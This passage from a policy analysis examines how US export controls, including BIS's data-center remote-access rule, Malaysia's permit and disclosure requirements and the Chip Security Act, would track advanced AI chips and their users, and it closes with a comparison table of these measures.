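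The control can also apply to chips already in a data center. Suppose a Japanese company buys 10,000 H100s for Japanese customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a company from Beijing. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the owner or operator would need BIS's authorization for the new use, even though no chips had moved. Data centers already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". If they comply, BIS will learn about existing clusters and their Chinese customers, which the AI Diffusion Rule's inventories would not have shown.

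Most of the information will stay with sellers. They have to find out how a foreign data center checks its customers, including whether anyone from a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls them, and keep a record. If the data center can't or won't explain, National Law Review treats this as a warning sign that the seller must resolve before shipping. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) goes further, saying the seller will be presumed to know of the prohibited use. Either way, a seller that finds nothing wrong does not send BIS a license application.

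BIS exempted capacity that companies use only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content. Anyone relying on it has to file an online report, so BIS should at least learn that the arrangement exists.

The rule may also bring in information about earlier sales. BIS claims in the rule's preamble that an older control already covered shipments made on behalf of a Chinese company, even when the chips went to someone else's data center. It gives the example of a Chinese company that used more than half of a data center's computing power remotely. According to Holland & Knight, BIS told companies that had violated this control to disclose the violation voluntarily. But Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable, and a company that disagrees with those claims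 has good reason not to disclose.

It is also uncertain whether BIS has the legal power to regulate rented capacity. As WilmerHale points out, BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. The bill had not become law when BIS issued the rule. If a court found that BIS had exceeded its powers, the license requirement for a change of customers would be more vulnerable than the one for shipping chips, which export law plainly covers.

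### Malaysia's records and proposals to locate chips

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to get a permit to move high-performance American chips through the country, including chips that are only in transit, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*. The permits give the government a record of chip movements, but they would not show how many chips remain in Malaysian data centers.

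The Vanguard USA reports that in November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there would also have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. This could become a better national record than any the United States has for Malaysia, because it would cover American, Chinese and Malaysian owners. Officials could compare the imports with American license applications and sellers' reports, and use the power figures as a rough check. A data center with 10,000 H100s in full use would draw about 14 megawatts. If an operator claimed to have that many but the data center drew only 5 megawatts, the operator would have to explain the difference, since the chips might be idle or no longer there.

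The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would go further by requiring advanced chips to be equipped, before export, with a way to verify their location. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was somewhere other than its declared location. The bill would also let Commerce keep a record of exported chips with their locations and current users, which is more than the AI Diffusion Rule required of anyone. It would not cover chips that never left the United States. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

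The US government had also reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments of AI chips to catch smugglers, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Investigators can use trackers to see where a suspicious shipment went, but the trackers cover only the shipments that officials select.

The table compares the AI Diffusion Rule with the later measures. "Each application" means BIS receives information only when a seller asks for a license.

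| Measure | Countries covered | Buyers covered | Detail about each facility | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule (2025, never enforced) | All, but not sales within the United States | All, with inventories only from UVEUs and NVEUs | Chips or total TPP at each UVEU or NVEU data center | Inventories twice a year; other records mostly for each sale |
| Diversion guidance (May 2025) | All | Mainly new or suspicious customers | Sellers' own checks, on file | No regular filing |
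| UAE rule (July 2026) | UAE | Licenses for everyone except the government and ten named companies | None for the exempt buyers | Each application |
| Saudi licenses | Saudi Arabia | All | Addresses of the parties | Each application, plus reports from Humain |
| China rule (January 2026) | China and Macau | Buyers of chips such as the H200 | Security measures and intended remote users | Each application, with a test certificate for each shipment |
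| Worldwide draft (withdrawn March 2026) | All | All, with stricter terms for large purchases | On-site inspections | Never took effect |
| Five-country licenses (November 2026) | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Buyers without a US headquarters or parent | Addresses of the parties | Each application |
| Exclusion for US-headquartered buyers (November 2026) | The same five | Buyers with a US headquarters or parent | Depends on the fields in the seller's report | Reports by sellers |
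| Data-center control (November 2026) | All | Data centers providing over 12 million TPP to companies from D:5 or Macau | Customer checks, mostly on file with sellers | Each application, including after a change of use |
| Malaysian disclosure (announced November 2026) | Malaysia | Data centers of any ownership | GPU imports and power use | Depends on the final requirements |
| Chip Security Act (bill, as introduced) | All except the United States | All buyers of exported advanced chips | Location and current user of each chip, if Commerce keeps the record | Depends on Commerce's regulations |
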